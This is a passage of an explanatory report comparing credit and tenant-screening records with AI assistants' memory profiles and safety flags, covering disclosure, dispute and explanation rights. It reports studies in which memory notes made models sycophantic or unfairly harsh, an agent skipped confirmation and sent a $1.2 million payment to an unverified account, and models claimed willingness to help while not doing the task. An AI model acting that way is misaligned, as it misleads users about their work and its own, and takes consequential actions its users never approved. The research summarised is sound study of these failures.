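| Detector flags only 0.1% of honest accounts | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 account in 100 is misused | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Catching more of the culprits hardly helps. What helps is flagging fewer honest people, or using the detector only where misuse is more common.

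In the first version, a flagged account is about 87 times as likely to be misused as an average one. That is a good reason to look more closely or slow a response down, but not to block someone, because the provider would be blocking about ten honest users for each dishonest one.

A second detector's mistakes are likely to be related to those of the first. If one classifier wrongly flags a security tester's requests as an attack, the next probably will too. A second check would help a great deal if the mistakes were independent. Running the flagged accounts through another detector with the same error rates would then leave about 900 misused accounts and 100 honest ones.

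An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 10,000 of the honest accounts belong to security testers and that the detector flags 40% of them. They would receive 4,000 of the 9,990 false flags despite holding 1% of the honest accounts. The provider could still truthfully report that its detector wrongly flags 1% of honest users.

### What a comparable study of assistants would require

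Nobody outside the providers can calculate such figures for a real assistant. OpenAI's safety summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, but that average doesn't show how many people have a false summary. A study like the FTC's could, but researchers would have to solve some problems that the FTC didn't face.

A study of these errors would need a random sample of users, which only a provider can draw. The provider could supply the sample under code numbers, as the credit agencies did for the FTC, whose staff never learned anyone's name. But a simple random sample of 1,001 people would be far too small to measure errors in flags. At the rates in the invented example, it would include about eleven flagged users, and probably only one of them would have misused the account. The researchers would have to sample flagged accounts separately and in much larger numbers.

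They would also need a snapshot of everything that could affect how each person is treated, including inferences, predicted categories and flags, along with the conversations behind them. An export that leaves out the memory entries, as ChatGPT's now appears to, would not be enough.

The results would have to include the share of people with at least one wrong entry, as well as the share of entries that are wrong. In Dash and colleagues' study, the 65 people with saved entries had about 32 each. If the 4% of entries that were unsupported were spread at random, about 72% of those people would have at least one. The unsupported entries are probably concentrated in fewer people, but a low error rate per entry could easily leave most users with at least one error.

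Errors would be harder to identify than they were in credit reports. A lender can check whether a payment arrived. If an entry says that a user fears failure, the user is the best source but can still be wrong, since people may reject a true description because they dislike it. Trained reviewers could compare each entry with the original conversation and record separately whether the user said it, whether the evidence supports it and whether the user accepts it. Independent experts would need to review flagged accounts without knowing the detector's result, because a user who had misused an account would have reason to deny it. The experts should also review some accounts without flags to estimate how much misuse the detector misses.

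Finally, the researchers would have to find out which errors matter. FICO could put a corrected report through a fixed formula and get a new score. An assistant has no such formula, and its answers vary even when the profile stays the same. The closest the researchers could come is to run the same requests many times with the original profile and with a corrected one, then check whether the answers differ more between the two profiles than they do within each. For safety records, they would compare refusals, delays and transfers to a weaker model. Only the provider could run these tests on the system its customers use, so the researchers would need its cooperation at this stage too, as the FTC needed FICO's.

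## How the record changes the way a person is treated

A record affects a person only when someone acts on it, as when a landlord uses a tenant-screening report to accept or refuse an applicant. An assistant rarely makes such a clear decision, so its records mostly change the answers it gives. It may agree more readily, criticise more harshly, leave something out or refuse. The user may also get slower responses or a weaker model.

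### From several records to one recommendation

The credit, eviction and criminal records in a tenant-screening report measure different things, but screening companies often reduce them to one score or recommendation. In some cases, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials*, the landlord receives only that score or recommendation. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) surveyed 400 California landlords and found that almost two-thirds had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation.

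A single score saves time but hides which record lowered it. One applicant might score badly because of an unpaid credit card and another because of an eviction case that she won. A landlord who would overlook the eviction case can't tell the two applicants apart. The advocacy group Upturn, in *Response to the FTC’s Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, argues that scores encourage landlords to apply rigid rules and give applicants no chance to explain. A landlord could fairly reply that a rigid rule leaves less room for prejudice than a personal impression does, but only if the rule measures something that matters to a tenancy.

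Wonyoung So, a housing researcher at MIT who also worked on the TechEquity survey, tested how landlords read these reports by having them assess simulated ones (*Which Information Matters?*, 2022). The landlords tended to apply blanket policies, rejecting any applicant with a certain kind of record whatever the details. They also confused the existence of a record with its outcome, for example by treating an eviction filing as an eviction, and on average they leaned towards the report's risk assessment. Landlords lose no rent by turning down an imaginary tenant, so they might be more flexible with a real flat to fill. But confusing filings with evictions would be a serious mistake in practice, since many filings don't end in eviction.

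### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas led a lawsuit in Massachusetts against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, on behalf of applicants who used housing vouchers. According to Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, a public authority pays on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent, directly to the landlord. SafeRent's score did not account for these payments, and landlords could not adjust the score. The plaintiffs argued that it therefore overstated the risk of renting to voucher holders and disproportionately affected Black and Hispanic applicants.

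SafeRent argued that it only supplied a report and that landlords made the decisions. Fortune (2024) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers and the US Department of Justice argued that the company could still be accountable because its algorithm plays a role in access to housing. The judge refused to dismiss those claims.

The case ended in a $2.275 million settlement, which the court approved on 20 November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not include scores, or accept-or-decline recommendations based on them, in reports on voucher holders. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) adds that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher. If SafeRent develops a new score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it.

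The parties settled, so the court never decided whether the score discriminated or how well it worked. Shennan Kavanagh of the National Consumer Law Center, which helped represent the plaintiffs, said in a 2024 statement that there is "no evidence" that such data predicts whether tenants pay their rent. She was not neutral, but the requirement for outside validation addresses that doubt.

### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

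A lawsuit against CoreLogic, another screening company, shows in more detail how a record can lead to a refusal. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, checked him with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE, which searches for criminal records that match the landlord's criteria for the type, severity and age of an offence. CrimSAFE found a match and reported "Record(s) Found".

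The leasing agent could not see what the record was because WinnResidential had changed the settings to hide the details from on-site staff, worried that their commissions would influence their decisions. The report included an instruction to verify that the record applied to the applicant, but the agent just told Arroyo that Mikhail's application had failed. In December Arroyo learned that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was no longer pending by the following April, and WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, 14 months after it had turned him down.

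Arroyo and a local housing group sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. A trial court ruled in 2023 that the Act did not apply to the company. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed with that reasoning but still decided for CoreLogic. It held that the Act does not exclude any type of defendant, so a screening company can be liable if it directly causes a refusal. It found that CoreLogic had not done so, because WinnResidential chose the criteria, hid the details and made the decision. The court also ruled that the housing group had no standing to sue, and reversed an award to Arroyo over access to her son's file.

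The ruling is persuasive about who controlled the settings, but less so about how people used the result. The court wrote that no landlord using CrimSAFE could reasonably believe that CoreLogic made its decisions. Yet WinnResidential, answering an earlier complaint by Arroyo, had said it didn't know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The agent treated a match as a refusal even though the report included a request for a further check. A company whose customers can't adjust its score, as the plaintiffs alleged of SafeRent, might also find it harder to argue that the landlord made all the important choices.

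An assistant provider's own systems both write the record and use it, so the provider usually can't point to a separate decision-maker. That makes it clear who is responsible for the effect, but the effect is harder to see. Mikhail Arroyo's family knew that he had been turned down, but a ChatGPT user doesn't see the answer they would have received with a different profile.

### More agreement or more criticism

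Researchers can make that comparison by asking a model the same question with and without a profile. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and Penn State, did this with real users. For two weeks, 38 students replaced their usual chatbot with the study's, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had a model condense each student's conversations into a memory profile.

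The test questions were ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only conflicts in which the forum had decided that the poster was wrong. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority view of three human annotators about 81.5% of the time.

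| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the student's memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

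The changes are regression estimates, so adding them to the first column gives only a rough total. By that total, Gemini would side with the user in about 75% of answers, up from about 30%.

It isn't clear that the contents of the profiles caused this. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. Long conversations that had nothing to do with the student also made Llama 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini nine. The contents did seem to matter in a second test, on political topics, because the models' explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views.

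Newer models are also affected. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models with notes the models had written themselves. In one experiment, a user described a painful event, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness. In another, a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, after feedback that had let mistakes through. Each model could save a note about the conversation, which the researchers then loaded into new sessions where the model judged the user's work.

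Notes about kindness made the models more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22%. When it compared two poems, it preferred the user's weaker one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Notes about rigour made the models stricter, and this effect was stronger. Claude Opus 4.7 found fault with 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. All five models also gave too little credit to fully correct mathematical proofs.

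These users had asked for kindness or rigour, so they wanted some change in tone, but they had not asked the model to overlook errors or invent them. The results matter for reputation because a short note about what someone is like changed how the model judged unrelated work, and this put users who had asked for rigour at a disadvantage.

A note can also affect what an answer leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference about style could remove safety information from later answers to unrelated questions. A user might notice that an assistant has become flattering or harsh, but would have trouble noticing a missing warning.

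### When the record is of bad behaviour

None of these profiles recorded misconduct. A direct test of reputation would compare an assistant's answers to the same harmless question under two profiles that differ in one entry, such as "User has insulted the assistant and lied to get around a refusal". Published experiments of this kind are scarce. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) lists the danger among memory failures, as cases where a remembered minor or resolved issue leads to a more severe response. But the nearest experiments put the bad behaviour in the same conversation rather than in a stored record.

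*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on the same prompts after polite exchanges, after rude ones and after none. It scored the answers from 0 to 1 by averaging eight automatic measures, including readability and grammar. In English, all five models scored higher after a polite history than after a rude one. The gap was largest for Llama 3 (0.639 against 0.578) and tiny for GPT-4o Mini (0.620 against 0.611). In Spanish, three of the five scored higher after the rude history. None of the eight measures tests whether an answer is correct, so the study is weak evidence that rude users get worse help.

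Current models can react strongly to abuse while it is happening. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks, such as fixing code, while the user became more insulting over five messages. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended the conversation in 24 of 48 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. Four other models never ended it. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, always said they were still willing to help, but visibly worked on the task in only eight and seven of their final replies, respectively. GPT-5.5 kept working in 38.

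Each conversation started afresh, so the study doesn't show how a model would treat the same person the next day. It is still unknown whether a written note about the abuse would make the model curt or wary, or have no effect on how it answers a polite new request. Account-level checks do respond to past conduct, but the provider's software imposes those consequences by design.

### Can a mark confirm itself?

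If such notes do make an assistant warier, they could produce the behaviour they describe. Suppose a security tester's profile contains the entry "User tries to obtain attack code". She asks a routine question about an attack and gets a vague answer. She rephrases it three times, adding more technical detail, and then writes something rude. A system that updates her profile from this history could treat the four requests and the insult as evidence that the entry was right, although a good first answer would have prevented all but the first request.

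She needn't even lose her temper. If each attempt counts as another risky request, rephrasing alone could prolong OpenAI's account-level checks.

Researchers have observed parts of this process separately. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examines how poor help affects users, based on about 777,000 English conversations from 2023. The odds that a user's next message was hostile were roughly twice as high after a refusal as after other replies, or 1.7 times as high after adjusting for hostility in the user's previous message. Apologies had a similar association with hostility, but hostile messages were still uncommon. The study's word-matching detector flagged 3.2% of the messages that followed an apology and 1.7% of the others.

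This does not prove that refusals make people angry. The conversations came from a site for comparing models, where many users tried to provoke the models, and someone who asks for forbidden material may be more hostile to begin with. The data had no user identifiers, so Zeng and colleagues could not compare the same person's behaviour across conversations. Their detector was also crude, and in an audit only about 40% of its flags were correct.

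Some evidence also suggests that a model can treat a lack of cooperation as information. In tests with simulated users, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that when a user declined to discuss a personal attribute, the agent's next guess shifted towards the more sensitive possibilities. The finding is an association, and the guesses were about traits rather than conduct. But a wrongly suspected user could face a similar problem if refusing to explain a request made the request look worse.

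The complete loop has been argued for but not demonstrated. Mehta and colleagues report noticing a "downward spiral" in their own use of chatbots, in which rude prompts got less useful answers and users then became ruder. However, their experiment used prepared prompts, so it could not show how real users would respond to a bad answer. A provider could test the loop by hiding an existing mark from the model for a random half of the marked accounts, then comparing how often users in each half rephrased, became hostile or received new marks. The test would have to exclude marks that protect someone from serious harm.

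### When the assistant acts for the user

In ordinary chat, the effects of a reputation profile are mostly trivial compared with the 14 months that Mikhail Arroyo waited for a home. A user who gets a curt or flattering answer can ask again, ignore it or try another assistant. The main exceptions are answers that people rely on for their health or safety, where a missing warning could do serious harm.

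The objection is weaker for agents that buy things, fill in applications or negotiate for their users, because an agent's mistake can take effect before the user sees it. Liang and colleagues also tested this kind of use by having models do minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, for a user who grew tired of confirming each step. The models saved notes about this, then worked on simulated tasks with much higher stakes that required asking the user or running a check before acting. In one example, an agent with such a note sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

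Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The effect was about as large in everyday situations as in programming, although all the notes came from programming.

Part of the problem was how the models wrote the notes. A user who says "no need to check with me" during a clean-up has given permission only for that clean-up. If the note says only "do not ask for confirmation", an agent that follows it literally will fail to ask in every other situation where it should. Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the original instructions, and it rated 93% of the notes as broader. More careful notes would not completely solve the problem, because the two models also acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases when they had the full transcript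 of the original conversation instead of a note.

These agents erred by trusting their users too much, so the experiment shows that a remembered remark can change consequential actions, but not that a bad reputation would. No comparable experiment has tested an agent that has a damaging note about its own user while applying for housing or negotiating a price on that user's behalf.

Suppose Maya asks an agent to find her a flat, and her profile includes a note that she tends to fall behind on bills. The agent might skip flats at the top of her budget, offer a larger deposit than the landlord wanted, or mention her late payments in the application. She could lose a home she could afford, even though no landlord had turned her down and no screening company had reported anything about her. If the note were true, the same caution might keep her out of a flat she couldn't pay for. Asking her about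 the note before narrowing the search would let her confirm or correct it.

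## What the person is shown

If Maya's agent asked her about the note before narrowing its search, she would learn that the note exists, what it contains, and that it was about to affect which flats she saw. People often get only one or two of these three disclosures. A renter may know that a screening company has a file on her without being able to read it, or she may read the whole file and still not know which entry led to her rejection.

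### File disclosure under the FCRA

In 1969, when Senator Proxmire introduced the bill that became the FCRA, he told the Senate that many agencies refused to show people their files. He thought they might be afraid of lawsuits and wanted to protect their sources. According to a Senate report from the same year, quoted in the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; File Disclosure* (2024), companies reporting to insurers generally wouldn't even admit to having made a report.

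The Act gave people a right to see their files on request. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* section, an agency must disclose all the information in the file, where it came from, and who obtained a report in the past year, or in the past two years if the report was for a job. The big credit agencies and nationwide tenant-screening companies must do this free once a year.

The main exception is that an agency doesn't have to include "risk scores or predictors" when it discloses a file. People can separately request scores that predict how they will handle credit, along with the main factors that lowered those scores. But as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out, the Act does not require companies to disclose other risk scores, such as those for tenants. A rental applicant can therefore read the eviction record that lowered her score but may never see the score itself,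 even if the score was all the landlord received.

Some companies have also tried to read the right narrowly. Industry groups argued that an agency has to disclose the whole file only if the person asks for the complete "file", not a "report". A federal appeals court rejected this in *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022), ruling that people don't need to use any "magic words". The CFPB took the same view in its 2024 opinion, which it withdrew in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal doesn't affect the court's ruling. In an older case, the screening company First Advantage SafeRent agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty after the FTC alleged that it had told people who faxed requests for their files to post the requests instead, a delay that can matter to someone waiting to hear about a flat.

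A file can also omit the source of its information. RentGrow allegedly failed to disclose LexisNexis data as a source, according to GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million Over Tenant Screening Reports*. Correcting a supplier's error at one screening company won't stop the supplier from passing it to other companies.

A bigger obstacle is that people have to know which company to ask. TechEquity asked more than 1,000 California renters to name the company that had screened them. Only 3% named a screening company or credit agency, while 76% named their landlord or property manager. Some of those landlords may have done the checks themselves, but most of these renters probably didn't know that another company might have a file on them.

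### Adverse-action notices

A rental applicant who has never heard of a screening company can still learn about its report from an adverse-action notice. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a report must give the company's name and contact details, and explain that the applicant can dispute errors and get a free copy of the report within 60 days. According to the CFPB, a landlord may also have to give notice after asking for a co-signer, or for a larger deposit or higher rent than other applicants pay.

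Some job applicants should hear sooner. When an agency sends an employer a damaging public record, such as a conviction, the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* section requires it either to notify the applicant at the same time and name the employer, or to maintain strict procedures to keep such records complete and up to date.

An adverse-action notice doesn't have to explain the decision. The U.S. Code requires only a statement that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does require lenders to give reasons, but according to NCLC, the only federal appeals court to consider the question ruled that residential leases are not credit under that law. A rejected renter can get the report but may have to guess which entry affected the decision.

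Many renters apparently don't receive an adverse-action notice at all. In 2023 NCLC published a survey of lawyers, advocates and counsellors who help renters. Of the 161 who answered a question about private landlords, 48% said landlords rarely or never gave adverse-action notices, and another 34% said they did so only sometimes. When landlords did give notice, they usually gave it orally, according to 53% of respondents. A lawyer in Louisiana wrote that clients typically heard only that the problem was "their credit" or an eviction record, and were not told of their right to a copy of the report. A lawyer in South Carolina had clients who received no notice and could not find out which company had issued the report.

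These respondents mostly see renters who have had trouble, so the true rates may be better. Some notices also come by email from a screening company that the applicant doesn't recognise, and may go unread. Still, 56% of respondents said that subsidised landlords, whom federal rules require to give reasons for a rejection, usually or always did so, while 20% said the same of private landlords. The two kinds of landlord differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a legal duty to explain has some effect, even if many landlords ignore it.

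### A 400-page file at Sift

Fraud-detection companies' records resemble a provider's safety records more closely than credit files do. One of these companies, Sift, looks for stolen credit cards, identity theft and abusive behaviour for clients that in 2019 included Airbnb, Yelp and Coinbase. That April, a Wall Street Journal columnist wrote that Sift could not produce an individual's file on request. By June it could, and New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill asked for hers. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted her article about it as *I got access to my secret consumer score. Now you can, too*.

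The file was more than 400 pages long. It contained every message Hill had sent to Airbnb hosts, including complaints about mould and ants in a house she had rented for Thanksgiving, as well as years of Yelp delivery orders and a record of each time she had opened the Coinbase app on her phone. There was no overall score, but many entries had a percentage rating for whether the activity was, for example, "abuse" or "account takeover".

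Hill learned far more about what was in her file than most ChatGPT users can learn about their safety records. But her article gives no sign that she found out whether any company had treated her differently because of the ratings. A high fraud rating might have led to a blocked order, an extra identity check, or nothing at all.

Few others had asked for their files. Sift's chief executive, Jason Tan, told Hill that "we haven't seen much of a response" to the offer. Zeta Global, which identifies people with a lot of money to spend, had received ten requests since opening an online form in August. Hill's explanation, that most people had never heard of these companies, is plausible, though some may not have cared. Another company, Kustomer, first promised her a report and later told her to request the data from the businesses that used its service.

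ChatGPT and Claude users at least know which company to ask, but they may not know there is anything to ask for beyond what the memory page in their settings shows.

### What ChatGPT and Claude users can see

OpenAI gives three reasons why a detail may be missing from ChatGPT's memory summary: it is less relevant, it comes from a source that the summary doesn't display individually, or it is "unsuitable for the summary". OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. Maya could read a summary that doesn't mention her late rent and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT doesn't have that information.

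ChatGPT may also show a list called Sources below a response, with the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. This is quicker and more specific than an adverse-action notice because it comes with the answer and can point to a particular record. However, OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor, and the list doesn't show how the answer would have differed without those sources.

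A user can get some idea of how memory affects an answer by asking the same question in a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option, which doesn't use existing memories. Maya could ask there whether she can afford a bigger flat, then compare the answer with the one from her regular chat. One comparison wouldn't prove much, because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway and this option doesn't rule out the use of safety records.

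Anthropic makes a stronger promise, telling users that "everything Claude remembers" appears under Topics in their settings, where they can open and read each entry. When Claude refers to an earlier conversation, it also gives a citation linking to that conversation. Anthropic doesn't describe similar citations for topics, so users may be able to read an entry without knowing when it has influenced an answer.

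That promise should not be read as covering safety records, because it appears on a help page about memory that doesn't mention account flags or other safety records. A flag that Anthropic's safety systems set on an account would not be something Claude "remembers" in this sense. Anthropic evidently keeps or can assemble some record of misuse, since its threat intelligence reports describe what particular users did with Claude. An empty Topics page is therefore not evidence that an account has no flags.

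| Record | That it exists | What it contains | That it affected a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Shown in settings | Summary, possibly incomplete | Sources, possibly incomplete |
| ChatGPT age category | Shown in settings | The category, without the evidence for it | General list of restrictions |
| OpenAI's account-level checks | Described in general terms | General criteria only | Notice if a check fails |
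| ChatGPT safety summaries | Described in general terms | No way to view them announced | Not among the listed types of source |
| Claude memory | Shown in settings | Every topic | Citations for past chats only |

The records with the most serious consequences are generally the hardest for users to see. The age category is a partial exception because users can look it up.

Downloading a copy of the account's data may not fill these gaps. Anthropic includes all memory data in its exports, so they should contain any inference that Claude has saved as a topic. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's exports apparently leave out memory entries. Neither company states on its memory help page whether exports include flags, safety summaries or predicted categories.

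Anthropic says that owners of Claude's workplace plans can't view an individual's memories, but that administrators can export memory entries along with conversations. Under the FCRA, a file disclosure has to name everyone who obtained a report, but Anthropic's page doesn't mention notifying employees when an administrator exports their memory entries.

### The European right of access

People may have a legal right to more than they get from the export button. Loomba and Leong point out that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so a provider can't assume a conclusion is exempt just because its own system drew it.

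Article 15 of the GDPR goes further and provides for all three disclosures. When a person asks, a company must confirm whether it is processing data about them and give them a copy. For certain automated decisions, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. Read literally, the first two duties cover a flag on a named user's account, whether or not the standard export includes it, although a provider might argue that an exception applies. The third duty applies at least to decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A slower reply from ChatGPT probably would not qualify, but losing access to a tool that someone needs for work might.

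The European Union's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what the third duty requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, indicated that she couldn't afford it. When she sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. The score it sent her showed very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

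In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had done enough. CK went back to court, and the new court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the personal data behind her score, the formula, and the values the company had assigned to her. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the company's account was true.

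The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet owed an explanation even though it hadn't refused the contract itself, because a score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of an earlier ruling.

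A provider could explain an answer by running the user's request with and without a memory entry or flag, as researchers have done with profiles, and reporting whether the answer changed. This would be more useful to Maya than a technical description of the model, and more reliable than asking ChatGPT why it answered as it did, since the model might generate a false reason.

CK's case also shows that a right to an explanation can be slow to enforce. More than five years passed between the first court's decision and the CJEU's ruling, which still left the Austrian court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

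### Whether disclosure would help abusers

Providers have a good reason to keep some details of their safety systems secret. If an attacker learned that 20 suspicious requests in a day would trigger a flag, he could stop at 19. Even if he could see only whether an account had been flagged, he could send different versions of a request from several accounts and gradually work out what the detector looks for.

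But a provider can disclose that a flag exists, what it does and how long it lasts without revealing the detection rule. For example, it could write, "Because of recent cybersecurity requests, this account has additional checks until 14 March. Some responses will take longer." This tells an attacker little he couldn't work out from the delays. OpenAI has already published the general criteria for starting and ending its account-level checks. An honest user is less likely to look for such signs. The subscriber who noticed a change in Codex in February 2026 had to turn on detailed logs to discover that an older model was answering.

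Most of the people who received such notices might be honest. In the invented example of rare misuse, the detector flagged about ten honest users for each dishonest one. If the provider kept the flags secret, those honest users wouldn't know to complain, and the provider would hear about fewer of its mistakes.

Congress made a similar compromise in credit law. It required agencies to show people their files but let them withhold risk scores and, unless the person sues, the sources they interviewed for an investigative report. Sift went further by showing Hill its fraud ratings for individual events. This suggests that a fraud-detection company can disclose some of its judgments and stay in business, but the evidence is weak because so few people had asked for their files.

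A notice without details is hard to contest, however. The developer who complained about OpenAI's "cyber abuse" warning knew he had been flagged but not for which request, so he could hardly argue that it was harmless. Naming the request would help him, but it would also help an attacker testing the detector. Under the CJEU's approach to trade secrets, a company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Similarly, an independent reviewer could examine a flagged request without the provider revealing its detection rule to the user. Such a review would cost money and take time, so it makes more sense for a permanent block than for a week of slower answers.

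Sometimes even a bare notice would be dangerous. If a user appears to be planning an attack on someone, telling him about the flag could prompt him to hide his plans or act sooner. The GDPR allows countries to restrict the right of access by law when this is necessary and proportionate to protect other people. A provider could also delay the notice until the danger has passed.

These arguments for secrecy are much weaker for a safety summary about suicide, because the user is not trying to evade detection. A different concern is that someone in crisis might stop confiding in ChatGPT after learning that it keeps a note. But some people would rather know, and the note might be wrong about them. OpenAI could put the summary on a settings page for those who want to read it, without announcing it mid-conversation.

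## How errors are disputed and corrected

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had credit reports that listed a $240,000 student loan belonging to her ex-husband, and her score had fallen by about 85 points. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that she had disputed the debt twice with the three big credit agencies and then complained to the CFPB. All three agencies answered that they had verified the debt as hers. She tried a fourth time by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible for it. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it didn't believe the request had come from her.

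Sheppard sued in January. TransUnion settled soon after the article appeared, but her case against Equifax and Experian, which deny her allegations, was still pending when ProPublica reported on it again in May. Ordinary AI memory is much easier to correct than a credit file. A Claude user who finds a false memory entry can change it in a few seconds, although a deleted claim can come back. Safety records are harder to correct because users generally can't edit them.

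### The path of a credit dispute

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax describes in detail how the company handles disputes, which number about 765,000 a month. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Suppose Maya's Equifax report shows a store-card debt that she paid off last spring. She writes to Equifax and encloses a bank statement showing the payment. The process is free, and she doesn't have to prove her case at this stage. In *Norman v. Trans Union, LLC* (2020), a federal trial court rejected TransUnion's argument that people must show an entry is wrong before the agency has to investigate it.

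Equifax has five business days to notify the furnisher, here the bank behind the store card. It does this through e-OSCAR, an electronic system it owns jointly with three other agencies. An Equifax employee reduces Maya's letter to one or two numeric codes for the general type of dispute, sometimes adds a short description, and attaches her bank statement. If Maya had filed the dispute on the website, she would have had to choose from a list of ready-made descriptions that covers less than a quarter of the codes. The CFPB found that Equifax's procedures steered staff towards a few generic codes, and that the added descriptions were sometimes cryptic or garbled.

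The bank answers with a two-digit code indicating that the entry is accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. The bank cannot explain what it checked. Equifax then follows the code. According to the CFPB, Equifax did so without any review in the vast majority of disputes, and it relied on the answer even when the person's own documents cast doubt on it.

Equifax has 30 days to finish investigating Maya's dispute, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information during that time. The U.S. Code's section *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires it to correct or delete anything wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify, and to send her the result within five business days of finishing. If she still disagrees, she can add a statement to her file. Equifax may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it.

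The result of a dispute may be hard to understand. Equifax sent some people letters saying both that it had verified the disputed information and that it had deleted the item. Between February 2022 and May 2023, it also sent about 250,000 people letters saying that an investigation was still in progress when it had already ended.

Even if Maya wins, the debt may return, because the bank might sell its old accounts to a collection company that reports it again. By law, a deleted item can go back into the file only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the agency must tell the person within five business days. Equifax usually guarded against this by "suppressing" a deleted item, which hid it from reports but kept a trace so that the system could recognise it. But the system looked for a nearly exact match, so the same debt could get through under a new collector's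 name. In some cases Equifax had erased the item completely, which left nothing to match. The CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* page describes a similar allegation in a lawsuit that Experian is contesting.

Equifax had no code for a complaint that a deleted item had come back, so it would treat Maya's next letter as a new dispute. If it was her third about the same debt within 90 days, Equifax would presume it frivolous unless she had something new to add.

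### Why the error often survives

The same weakness existed when clerks checked disputes by telephone. According to Judge Cowen's opinion in *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997), someone used Jennifer Cushman's name, address and Social Security number to get three credit cards in 1993, while she was away at college. The thief, possibly a member of her household, ran up about $2,400. After Cushman told TransUnion that the debts weren't hers, a clerk called American Express and Chase and asked whether their cardholder details matched TransUnion's. They matched because the thief had given Cushman's real details, so the debts stayed in her report.

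The clerk couldn't reach Citibank, so TransUnion deleted that debt, but it restored the entry the following April after confirming it with the bank. When Cushman complained again, TransUnion repeated the same check on the other two debts. The error was fixed after she went to the lenders herself. A Citibank employee compared her handwriting with the card application and concluded that the application was fraudulent, and the other two lenders reached similar conclusions.

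A trial judge ended Cushman's lawsuit before the jury could decide it, but a federal appeals court revived her claim. The court held that a reinvestigation must be "something more than merely parroting information received from other sources". Asking a lender whether its record matches the credit agency's can catch a copying mistake, but not an error that began with the lender. An assistant that checked a doubtful memory entry against the rest of the profile would have the same problem, since several entries could come from one bad guess.

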